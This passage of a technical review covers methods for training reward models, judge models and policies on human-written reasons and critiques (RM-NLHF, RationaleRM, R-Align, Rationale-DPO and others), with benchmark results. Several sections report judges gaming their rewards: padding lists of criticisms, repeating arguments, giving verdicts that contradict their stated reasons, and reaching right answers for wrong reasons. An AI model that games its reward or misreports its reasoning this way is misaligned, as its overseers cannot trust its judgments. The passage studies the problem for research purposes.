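The newest methods reportedly narrow the gap without human labels. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write several rubrics and keep the one that best separates a set of sample responses. The model then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. The resulting scores aligned 9% better with scores from expert rubrics than the best rival generator's scores did. A 9-billion-parameter policy trained on the rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than one trained with the strongest alternative. The method was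 compared only with other automatic methods, not with criteria from human comments.

RLBFF's results include reward models trained on criteria labeled by other models, but those comparisons are hard to interpret. One of these, RewardAnything, used 200 hand-picked criteria and four language models as annotators. It scored 83.1% on RM-Bench, almost level with RLBFF's plain model, but only 62.6% on JudgeBench. It has 8 billion parameters, while RLBFF's model has 70 billion. It also judges two responses together, and JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the right response in both orders. RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

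### Learning rubrics from preferences

Human preferences can also train the model that writes the rubrics. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, did this for long research reports. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts on each pair. The researchers then used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model to write a weighted rubric for each request. A judge model rates a report on every item of a rubric $c$, and the report's score is the weighted average of the ratings $v_k$:

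$$S(y \mid c) = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The items aren't strictly yes-or-no criteria, because the ratings run from 1 to 10 before rescaling. The generator gets +1 if its rubric gives the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. It also gets up to 4 points based on a judge model's rating of how sensible the rubric is, and loses a point if the format is invalid.

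The first column of results shows how often each kind of rubric ranked the preferred report higher on unseen pairs. The second shows the benchmark score of a research agent trained with those rubrics as its reward. The same agent scored 41.8 before training.

| Source of the rubrics | Agreement with experts | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
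| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5 | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric did no better than chance, so human authorship clearly isn't enough. The preference-trained generator scored about 5 points higher than GPT-5, a difference of 28 out of roughly 565 test pairs, and the agent trained on its rubrics improved several times as much. Almost all of the generator's gain came from the experts' choices, since it still reached 64.8% without the judge model's assessment of the rubric.

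Lv and colleagues describe 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper bound for the generator. The generator could exceed it, because the labels are majority votes and a model can predict a majority vote more often than one expert agrees with another.

A rubric can also earn the reward by ranking a pair correctly for the wrong reason. For the Suez pair, a rubric that rewards only brevity would rank A above B and earn the full point. Over thousands of pairs, such rubrics should score lower than sound ones, unless brevity correlates with quality. Comparing both a model's reasons and its verdicts with people's would reveal the problem sooner.

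Lv and colleagues could have tried something like this, because every expert had to write one to three sentences explaining each choice. The researchers used these notes only for auditing and quality control, not for training.

### A direct comparison from 2026

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what written reasons add. It compares two ways of deriving a constitution, a list of general principles for training a model. The older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to infer which principles would explain people's choices. The new method draws principles from the reasons that HelpSteer2's annotators wrote.

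One of their examples shows how the guesses can go wrong. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase it in English. The other, which the annotator preferred, is longer and politely asks what the two words mean. A model given only this choice might infer that people like detail. But the annotator objected that the first response was "a little snarky" and dismissive.

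Survey participants strongly preferred the constitution from the new method, for themselves and for widespread use. But models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks of reasoning and bias. The participants were also judging a list of principles, which can sound wise without improving a model.

We also don't know whether the written reasons account for what people liked, because the new method added principles from a separate survey about how AI should behave and grouped and summarised the candidate principles differently. The model trained on the new method's constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. The survey is the more likely cause of that emphasis, because those themes were common in it, while the HelpSteer2 reasons were mostly about direct, correct answers.

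Lv and colleagues' data would allow a cleaner test. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, producing about 17,000 written justifications. Someone could train one rubric generator on the choices alone and another on the choices plus the justifications, keeping the reports, the judge model and the algorithm the same.

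## Rewarding judge models for finding the reasons people gave

RLBFF's reward model receives a criterion and predicts whether a response meets it. A judge model has to infer what matters in a comparison, and it can choose the right response for a bad reason. Two groups at Alibaba tried to fix this by giving a judge a higher reward when its reasons matched those written by human annotators. The resulting judges picked the better response more often than judges trained on verdicts alone, by about 2 points on average in one study and by 2 to 9 points in the other. Policies trained with these judges were also better. Neither study tested whether the reasons had to come from people.

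### Judges that write before they score

Reward models that write a critique before scoring date back to at least 2024, when *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues) introduced CLoud. CLoud writes a critique of a response, then predicts a single score from the response and the critique together. This lets the model check a date, for example, before it gives a score.

The critiques have to be good, though. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from various language models to the preference pairs used to train a reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised all five reported test scores, while critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered three of the five.

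In HelpSteer2-Preference, a judge model trained to copy people's reasons did worse than one that output only the winner. With reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own critique and verdict instead of copying. The reward is usually 1 if the verdict matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't.

Rewarding only the final answer works well for maths problems, because a model that reasons badly rarely gets the right answer. But a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. Suppose the judge picks A from the Suez pair once because B gives the wrong year, and once because A sounds more confident. Both judgments earn a reward of 1, so training reinforces both reasons equally. The judge could then give high rewards to any policy that learns to sound confident.

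### How often judges are right for the wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques on HelpSteer3 with human comments on the same pairs to measure how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge model. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. On a set of maths problems, by contrast, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

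These percentages depend heavily on how one measures a flawed critique. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, less than half the other figure. Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into one reference explanation, then checked whether each judge had identified its main points. In the first study, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the critiques, including its own. In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of flawed reasons, at 5.6%, but it was also compared with explanations it had written itself.

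The problem was common in smaller judges in both studies, and Lai and colleagues found that ordinary training can make it worse. When they rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with flawed reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

### A bonus for the right reasons

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback), adds a bonus to the usual reward:

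$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. To compute $R_{\text{process}}$, GPT-5-mini picks out the key arguments in the human comments and in the judge's critique, leaving out minor points. It then counts how many match. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same response. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, and recall $Q$ is the share of human arguments that the judge found. The F1 score combines them:

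$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

If F1 is above 0.5, $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

The researchers first tried recall alone, but the judge learned to list many criticisms so that some would match. F1 discourages this because every unmatched argument lowers precision. In longer training runs, the judge also began repeating the same argument several times, so the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to give a score of 0 to any critique with repeated arguments.

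The bonus matters most on easy pairs. If every verdict in a GRPO group is right, the rewards differ only in whether they include $\lambda$. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $\lambda$, as it did the small weight on length under summed GRPO, so a small bonus has as much effect as a large one. The judge learns only from the quality of its reasons in such a group, whereas it would learn nothing there from verdict-only rewards.

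### Predicting the bonus without human comments

Most preference data have no written reasons. RM-NLHF's full training set has about 164,000 pairs, and only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 come with human comments. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. They trained it on HelpSteer3, where they could use the comments to calculate the reward.

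MetaRM's prediction counts toward the reward only if the verdict is right, and only the part above 1 counts. If $\lambda$ is 1 and MetaRM predicts 1.6 for a correct judgment, the reward is 1.6. A prediction of 0.7 gives a reward of 1, and a wrong verdict earns 0 whatever the prediction.

As training changes the judge's critiques, a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate, so the researchers updated it at every step using new critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs. In a smaller experiment that used human comments for only half of HelpSteer3, updating MetaRM raised the judge's average score on seven benchmarks from 54.9% to 55.5% with one base model and from 62.7% to 63.6% with another. When the researchers left out MetaRM and gave the bonus only where comments existed, the averages were 53.5% and 61.7%.

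That last approach did even worse than never giving the bonus. Wang and colleagues blame inconsistent rewards across the two halves of the data. Higher rewards on one half can't alone explain the result, since GRPO compares a judgment only with others of the same pair. Perhaps the judge learned to look for sound reasons on one half and unlearned the habit on the other.

The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks for judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. RRM is another group's judge, trained with rewards for verdicts only.

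| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RRM | 58.9% |
| RM-NLHF's data, verdict reward only | 61.6% |
| RM-NLHF, bonus even when the verdict is wrong | 62.8% |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4% |

(The paper prints 64.8% for RM-NLHF, but the seven scores beside that figure average 63.4%.)

RM-NLHF beat RRM by 4.5 points, but the bonus added just under 2 of those points, and the rest came from other differences in training. The bonus helped on all seven benchmarks, including several on writing, even though every human comment came from HelpSteer3. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for the best comparable judge, but the paper doesn't report a verdict-only version at that size. Calculating the bonus increased training time by 17% to 26%.

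### Counting reasons one by one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a second Alibaba group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke the human comments down further. GPT-5 turned the HelpSteer3 comments on each pair into a list of atomic reasons, removing duplicates, vague remarks and points on which annotators contradicted each other. For evaluation, the researchers kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven reasons each. Their method is called RationaleRM.

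Each judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the judge's reasons with the human reasons and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A precise match scores 1, and a vague remark such as "B is less accurate" is supposed to score 0. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. Otherwise, a judge could get credit for two human reasons, such as a wrong year and repetition, by complaining that B is "inaccurate and wordy".

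Rationale consistency is the total score of the best set of matches, divided by the number of human reasons and averaged over all pairs. If a judge identifies B's wrong year exactly (1), partly describes the repetition (0.5) and misses the gap in A (0), it scores 1.5 out of 3, or 0.5, for that pair.

In one example, the task is to write advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Annotators preferred response B. They objected that A never named the game, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but found none of the four points. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", apparently without counting the characters.

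The best of 19 language models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The two OpenAI models were about equally accurate overall, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than the other's.

Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later, but nothing in the study suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

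### One judgment, two rewards

To train a judge, RationaleRM uses average precision, which rewards the model for putting matching reasons near the top of its list. Let $m_k$ be 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, let $P_k$ be the share of its first $k$ reasons that match, and let $n$ be the number of human reasons. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}(\text{right verdict}) \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\, m_k$$

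The Suez annotator gave three reasons: B has the wrong year, B repeats itself, and A leaves out the effect on trade. Suppose a judge prefers A and lists four reasons.

| Rank | The judge's reason | Match | Share matching so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B gives the wrong year | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | A has a friendlier tone | No | 1/2 |
| 3 | B repeats itself | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | A has a better opening | No | 1/2 |

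Average precision counts only the ranks where a reason matches, so it is (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. F1 is almost the same at 0.57, since precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. But if the two matching reasons came third and fourth, average precision would fall to 0.28 while F1 would stay at 0.57.

RationaleRM would give this judgment a reward of 0.56. Under RM-NLHF, the F1 score clears the threshold of 0.5, so the judgment would earn the full bonus. (RM-NLHF has an exception for fatal errors. If GPT-5-mini decides that the wrong year is one, it counts only that human reason. F1 then falls to 0.4 if all four of the judge's arguments count as key arguments, and the judge gets no bonus for having found the fatal error.)

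The two methods differ most when the verdict is right but none of the reasons match:

| Judgment | Verdict-only reward | RM-NLHF | RationaleRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right verdict, no matching reason | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right verdict, matches at ranks 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 + λ | 0.56 |
| Right verdict, exactly the three human reasons | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 |

RationaleRM gives no reward to a correct verdict without a matching reason, just as it gives none to a wrong verdict. If four judgments of a hard pair are wrong and four are right without a matching reason, all eight get a reward of 0 and the judge learns nothing from that pair. RM-NLHF would make the four right judgments more likely, along with any poor reasons they contain. RationaleRM avoids reinforcing those reasons, but it wastes some preference labels.

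RationaleRM also doesn't penalize long lists. Adding a fifth reason that doesn't match leaves the average precision at 0.56, and adding one that does match raises it. A judge therefore has an incentive to keep listing criticisms, and RM-NLHF had the same problem when it used recall. The five-reason limit applied only to evaluation, so it wouldn't have prevented this in training.

Neither method rewards the judge for good reasons if its verdict is wrong. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons in RationaleRM, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

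### RationaleRM's results

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, changing only the reward.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These are the largest gains from written reasons in any controlled comparison of reward models covered so far. The larger model also scored highest in the paper's comparison, but it led RLBFF's reasoning model by only 0.9 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 points (two pairs) on JudgeBench.

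The larger model's RM-Bench gain came from chat, where accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.9%, and code, where it rose from 81.3% to 84.4%. Accuracy didn't improve on maths or safety. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. A judge has to find the bug to do well on those pairs, so the reward plausibly taught the model to look for specific faults.

But the reward for reasons is also more finely graded, so RationaleRM can still rank eight judgments whose verdicts are all correct. Some of the improvement could therefore arise because the judge learns more from easy pairs. Training a third judge the same way, but rewarding it for matching reasons written by a model, would show whether the human reasons add anything more.

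The judge models' reasons also improved, at least on familiar data. The table gives rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on 207 creative-writing pairs with comments from different annotators.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse on both sets, consistent with Lai and colleagues' results. Adding the reward for reasons greatly improved them on HelpSteer3, but on creative writing it did little more than prevent the decline.

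The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 look for flaws in individual reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training, and fell to 0.05% with the reward for reasons. The human lists may explain much of that fall, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only points about problems or errors. Praise would hardly ever match anything on those lists, so the reward would discourage it whether or not the judge had learned to compare responses more carefully.

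### Do better reasons train better policies?

All three groups trained policies with their judges, and in each case the policy did better than one trained with a verdict-only judge. RationaleRM and R-Align both used Arena Hard v2, but with different policies, so the rows below aren't comparable with one another.

| Test | Verdict-only judge | Judge also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
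| RationaleRM, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| R-Align, 8B judge | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| R-Align, 14B judge | 55.9 | 60.2 |

RationaleRM's gain on hard prompts is within the margin of error, but its gain on creative writing is well outside it. The researchers suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge doesn't check.

In a direct comparison of the two policies on the same benchmark, the one trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of the time and lost 39%, averaged over four judges from different companies. Its lead ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to under 6 with Kimi K2.5 or Qwen3-Max. It also wrote shorter responses, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

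Another test checked the critiques more directly by measuring how useful they were to another model, which verdict accuracy doesn't measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same two candidate programs with a critique from one judge or the other, and had to write an improved version using only that critique. The resulting programs passed 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% of the time with the verdict-only judge's.

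R-Align is important here because most of its reference explanations didn't come from people. A judgment earned a reward of 1 only if its verdict was right and a checking model marked its reasons as capturing the main point of the reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the references, using human comments for the HelpSteer3 pairs and only the winning label for the others. Policies trained with the resulting judges still improved by about 2 points on average across eight benchmarks. It seems supervising the reasons can help even when a strong model supplies most of them.

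Lai and colleagues argue that sound reasons predict a judge's value in training far better than accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs where a judge had both the right verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.95 with the average score of the policy it trained, while accuracy alone correlated at only 0.37. However, much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy and the worst reasons, and whose policy collapsed during training. For the other six judges, the published figures give correlations of about 0.90 for right verdicts with sound reasons and 0.81 for accuracy alone. That difference is too small to establish with six judges from one model family.

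### Problems with matching reasons

An annotator's list is rarely complete. Suppose B also places the canal in Turkey and the annotator didn't notice. A judge that lists the wrong year and the repetition scores 0.67 under RationaleRM. If it lists the mistake about Turkey first, followed by the same two reasons, it scores only 0.39. RationaleRM would therefore train the judge to leave out a serious error, or at least to put it last. RM-NLHF penalizes the extra reason less, because F1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.67 and the judge would still get its bonus.

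Lai and colleagues reply that this is mostly a theoretical worry. They argue that good preference data must have fairly objective reasons behind it, because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom disagreed with the reference explanations. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote those explanations, so the agreement may show only that strong models notice the same things. RationaleRM compared models' reasons directly with the human reasons, and the best models found only about 40% of the human ones.

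Wang and colleagues take that 40% as a sign that language models can't yet replace human annotators. But we can't tell whether 40% is low without knowing how many of one person's reasons another person would give. That number might not be very high, since about two thirds of the responses in RLBFF's data had no criterion that all the annotators shared.

A harder problem is that the reasons a judge writes may not be the ones that determined its verdict. It could prefer A because A is shorter, then write a convincing complaint about the year given in B. RationaleRM requires the reasons to come before the verdict, but the model may already favour one response when it starts writing. The failed experiment that rewarded only the reasons shows that a judge's reasons and verdict can disagree. Rewarding the verdict as well restores agreement, but a judge could also get there by choosing a winner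 first and then finding reasons to match. The gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are some evidence against this, since finding better reasons for a verdict already chosen wouldn't make it more accurate. A more direct test would be to correct the year in B and see whether the judge's preference for A weakens.

Both methods also rely on another model to decide what matches. The RM-NLHF researchers checked their measure on 49 critiques they had labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini's F1 scores agreed with 42 of the 49 labels, or 86%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%, and the researchers used the same 49 critiques to choose among measures. When GPT-5-mini judged the critiques without seeing any human comments, it agreed with only 49% of the labels. The researchers acknowledge that matching errors make training less stable, but say that withholding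 the bonus from wrong verdicts keeps this under control.

RationaleRM's check was larger but less relevant to training. Two very different matching models gave almost identical consistency scores to the judges being compared ($R^2 = 0.983$). Those scores are averages over many pairs, so random errors mostly cancel out. In training, a single mistaken match can change which of eight judgments the model learns from. Two matching models could also make the same systematic errors.

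Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object to both methods for a different reason: they reduce a detailed human comment to one number. EnGRICH trains a model on 12,000 pairs with human comments to predict the key points that a good critique of any pair should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the number of points in each category, the bonus for a correct verdict is proportional to

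$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A judge that gets one of three points right and omits the other two scores 0.5. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, the score falls to 0.4.

EnGRICH also uses the marked points when every verdict on a pair is wrong and the judge would normally learn nothing. The judge rewrites one of its failed critiques with the marked points in view, but without being told which response people preferred. If the new verdict is right, the judge trains on the new critique. Li and colleagues report better results than with either earlier method on a range of benchmarks. On pairs without human comments, however, the key points are only a model's prediction of what a person would have noticed, and a wrong prediction affects both the reward and the rewritten critique.

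## Training the policy on written feedback

A judge trained on people's reasons still gives the policy only a score, but the policy can also learn from written feedback directly. It can learn to predict what a critic would write, or it can use a critique to improve a response and then learn to write the improved response without the critique. Both approaches have beaten training on preferences or rewards alone, sometimes by more than 40 points. But in all three studies examined closely here, the feedback came from models or programs, and in one of them the critic was about 30 times the size of the policy.

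### Predicting the reason for a preference

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added rationales to DPO by treating a preference and the reason for it as a single annotation. Suppose an annotator prefers A in the Suez pair and writes an explanation, $e$. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting both is the chance of the preference times the chance of the explanation given that preference:

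$$P(y_w \succ y_l,\, e \mid x) = P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; P(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

DPO already has a formula for the preference. For the explanation, the method shows the policy the prompt and both responses, asks why the winner is better, and takes the probability that the policy gives to the words of $e$. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the new loss is DPO's plus one term:

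$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The main experiments set $\gamma$ to 2 and used rationales written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, not humans, for existing preference pairs. The same model was then trained on them. GPT-4o compared the resulting policy's responses with those of a model trained only to imitate the winning responses. On the Orca DPO Pairs dataset, ordinary DPO's win rate levelled off at about 60% after 9,000 pairs. Rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. After training on only 1,000 pairs, it also won more often than it lost against the finished DPO model.

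Some of this advantage probably comes from shorter responses. GPT-4o was asked which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", and DPO's responses to the Orca test prompts were more than five times as long as rationale-DPO's. The paper prints three examples of its more general rationales, and in all three the criticism of the losing response is that it contains too much. A policy trained on rationales like these could do well with this judge just by learning to write shorter responses.

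Length doesn't fully explain Rationale-DPO's advantage over DPO. Rationale-DPO also did better on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length and where the two methods' responses were almost equally long. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Rationale-DPO scored 35.7% and DPO 34.9% after training on Orca, and 33.1% and 31.5% after training on UltraFeedback.

Learning to explain a preference may not change what a policy writes. The two terms in the loss use different inputs, so a flexible enough policy could minimise both by giving good explanations when asked and otherwise responding exactly as it would after DPO alone. Any benefit has to come through the shared weights, as it did when SMORM's dimension scores improved its preference output. For instance, to predict "B gives the wrong year", the policy has to represent the year as wrong, which could make it easier for the DPO term to discourage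 that mistake.

The rationale term is also much stronger than the DPO term. At the start of training, with the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO term pushes up each token of the winning response with a strength of 0.05. The rationale term pushes up each token of the rationale with a strength of 2, or 40 times as much, unless the code rescales it. Most of the training signal therefore teaches the model to write rationales.

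Tests with bad rationales confirm that the extra term affects responses. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each one belonged to a different prompt, the resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons with a policy trained on the originals. A policy trained on rationales reworded to mean the opposite won 10%. But the shuffled rationales may have done harm, since they teach a policy to write text unrelated to its prompt. A better control would replace each rationale with a relevant passage that gives no reasons, such as a neutral summary of the two responses. Without that control, we can't tell whether the reasons helped or whether extra training on sensible text kept DPO from degrading the policy.

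Explanations that pointed to details in the responses took longer to help than general ones about clarity or concision. With another base model, Zephyr-7B, policies trained on the general explanations won 55% to 58% of comparisons with DPO, while those trained on the detailed ones only tied. The researchers suggest that the policy learns general reasons faster because they recur across many examples.

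### An argument from information theory

Just and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rationales should reduce the number of examples a model needs. It concerns generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Write $Z$ for the preference, $S$ for the prompt and both responses, and $\theta$ for the trained model. With $n$ examples and a constant $s$ that describes how much the loss varies, the error is at most

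$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + I(\theta;S \mid Z)\big)} \;\text{ without rationales,} \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2s^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta\big)} \;\text{ with them.}$$

The mutual information $I(\theta;S \mid Z)$ measures how much the model has learned about the particular prompts and responses, apart from which responses won. Training with rationales replaces this term with $\delta + \eta$, which the theorem assumes is small.

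Requiring a small $\eta$ is a problem because $\eta$ is an upper limit on how uncertain the rationale remains once we know which response won. If a thousand different comments were equally likely after "A won", that uncertainty would be 6.9 nats, ten times the uncertainty in a coin toss. A comment like "B gives the wrong year" is useful because nobody could guess it from the label. The guarantee is therefore strongest for rationales that add almost nothing to the preference.

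The theorem also describes a different method, in which the model reads the rationale and predicts the preference. Rationale-DPO trains the model to predict the rationale, and users of the finished policy don't supply one. According to a related calculation in the paper, a rationale is most informative about the preference when the two responses alone leave the choice in doubt. This seems right, but the training data already include the preference, so a rationale matters only for the information it adds beyond that.

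### From a comment to a better response

A comment can also guide the policy. After the policy writes response B, someone can show it the complaint about the wrong year and ask it to try again. The second attempt may well be better than anything the policy would have written from the prompt alone.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer et al., 2023) presents a method called imitation learning from language feedback and tests it on summaries with comments written by people. The policy revises a response using a comment, a selection step picks a good revision, and the policy is trained to produce that revision from the original prompt. The comment isn't part of the prompt in this last step, so the trained policy doesn't need one. However, the policy learns nothing from failed revisions, and two methods from 2026 did better than versions of this approach.

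HelpSteer3 uses people's comments to improve responses after the policy has been trained. One model drafts a response, a second model trained on the comments criticises it, and a third edits the draft. This can improve drafts from any policy, but every request needs several model calls, and the policy will keep making the same mistakes because it doesn't learn from the edits.

### Learning to get it right the first time

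Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let a policy practise with a critic so that it can later do without one. The policy writes a first attempt $y_0$, the critic comments on it, and the policy writes a second attempt $y_1$ with the comment in view. Training then adjusts the probability of $y_1$ given only the original prompt. Across a group of $N$ attempts, the advantage of the $i$-th revision is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts:

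$$A_i = R(x, y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_0^j)$$

The choice of average matters. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and, with the critic's help, all eight second attempts are correct. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO's usual rule would subtract the average reward of the second attempts, which is 1, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

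An unbiased update would also correct for the policy having been given a critique when it generated the revision $y_1$. The correction multiplies the update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with it. If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 1 in 38,000. Ratios this extreme made training unstable even when Song and colleagues capped them, so they left out the correction and accepted a biased update.

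The other method trains the policy to predict the critique of its own attempt by adding $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$ to the loss for each critique $c$. This resembles rationale-DPO, except that the critiques are about the policy's latest responses. Both methods run alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the two attempts.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was Qwen3-235B. The table gives results for first attempts without feedback. Every result is a percentage except the last two, which a judge model scored out of 10. In the maths rows, the training data is in brackets.

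| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
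| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The policy in the "two attempts" column serves as a control because it also practised with critiques, but without either of the new losses. It learned to revise, yet its first attempts were usually no better than those of the policy that never saw a critique. On Binary Matrix, though, practising revision was nearly enough by itself. Another control replaced the critic's comments with a sentence stating only whether the attempt was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse, so the content of the critiques mattered.

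The gains were much smaller outside the puzzles, at 2 to 6 points on MATH500 over the better version of GRPO. The LitBench scores are hard to interpret, because a rival method that rewrote the prompt instead of training the policy reached 8.25. The same method scored 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained policy. WritingBench is better evidence for general writing, since it covers many kinds of writing and the policy had trained only on stories. Self-distillation led on WritingBench by about 0.4 points.

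The critic's size makes the puzzle results less impressive. In one of the paper's examples, the critique of a failed maze attempt traces the route to the destination. In another, the critic corrects an addition in a maths problem and states the total, which is the final answer. Song and colleagues argue that critiques are cheaper to collect than full demonstrations. That may be true when people write them, but a 235-billion-parameter model that can explain the route can also write out a solution. The table doesn't include a policy trained directly on the critic's solutions, so we don't know whether the policy learned more from critiques than it would have from copying those solutions.

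Rewarding only the final answer can also teach bad reasoning. In one logic puzzle, five people each either tell the truth or lie, and the critic's feedback is to test assumptions for contradictions. The policy's second attempt describes this plan over 14 steps without carrying it out, then gives the correct answer. Self-distillation would reward the whole text, including those steps, much as a verdict-only reward trains a judge to repeat poor reasons.

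Predicting critiques plausibly helps when successes are rare. The untrained policy solved 0.1% of Binary Matrix problems, so only about one group of eight attempts in 125 would contain a success. The other 124 groups provide no training signal for GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, but every failed attempt still comes with a critique to predict. Song and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that predicting critiques changes the model's internal representation in ways that rare rewards can't. They don't prove that these changes improve the model's answers, and irrelevant critiques could also satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

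### The policy as its own teacher

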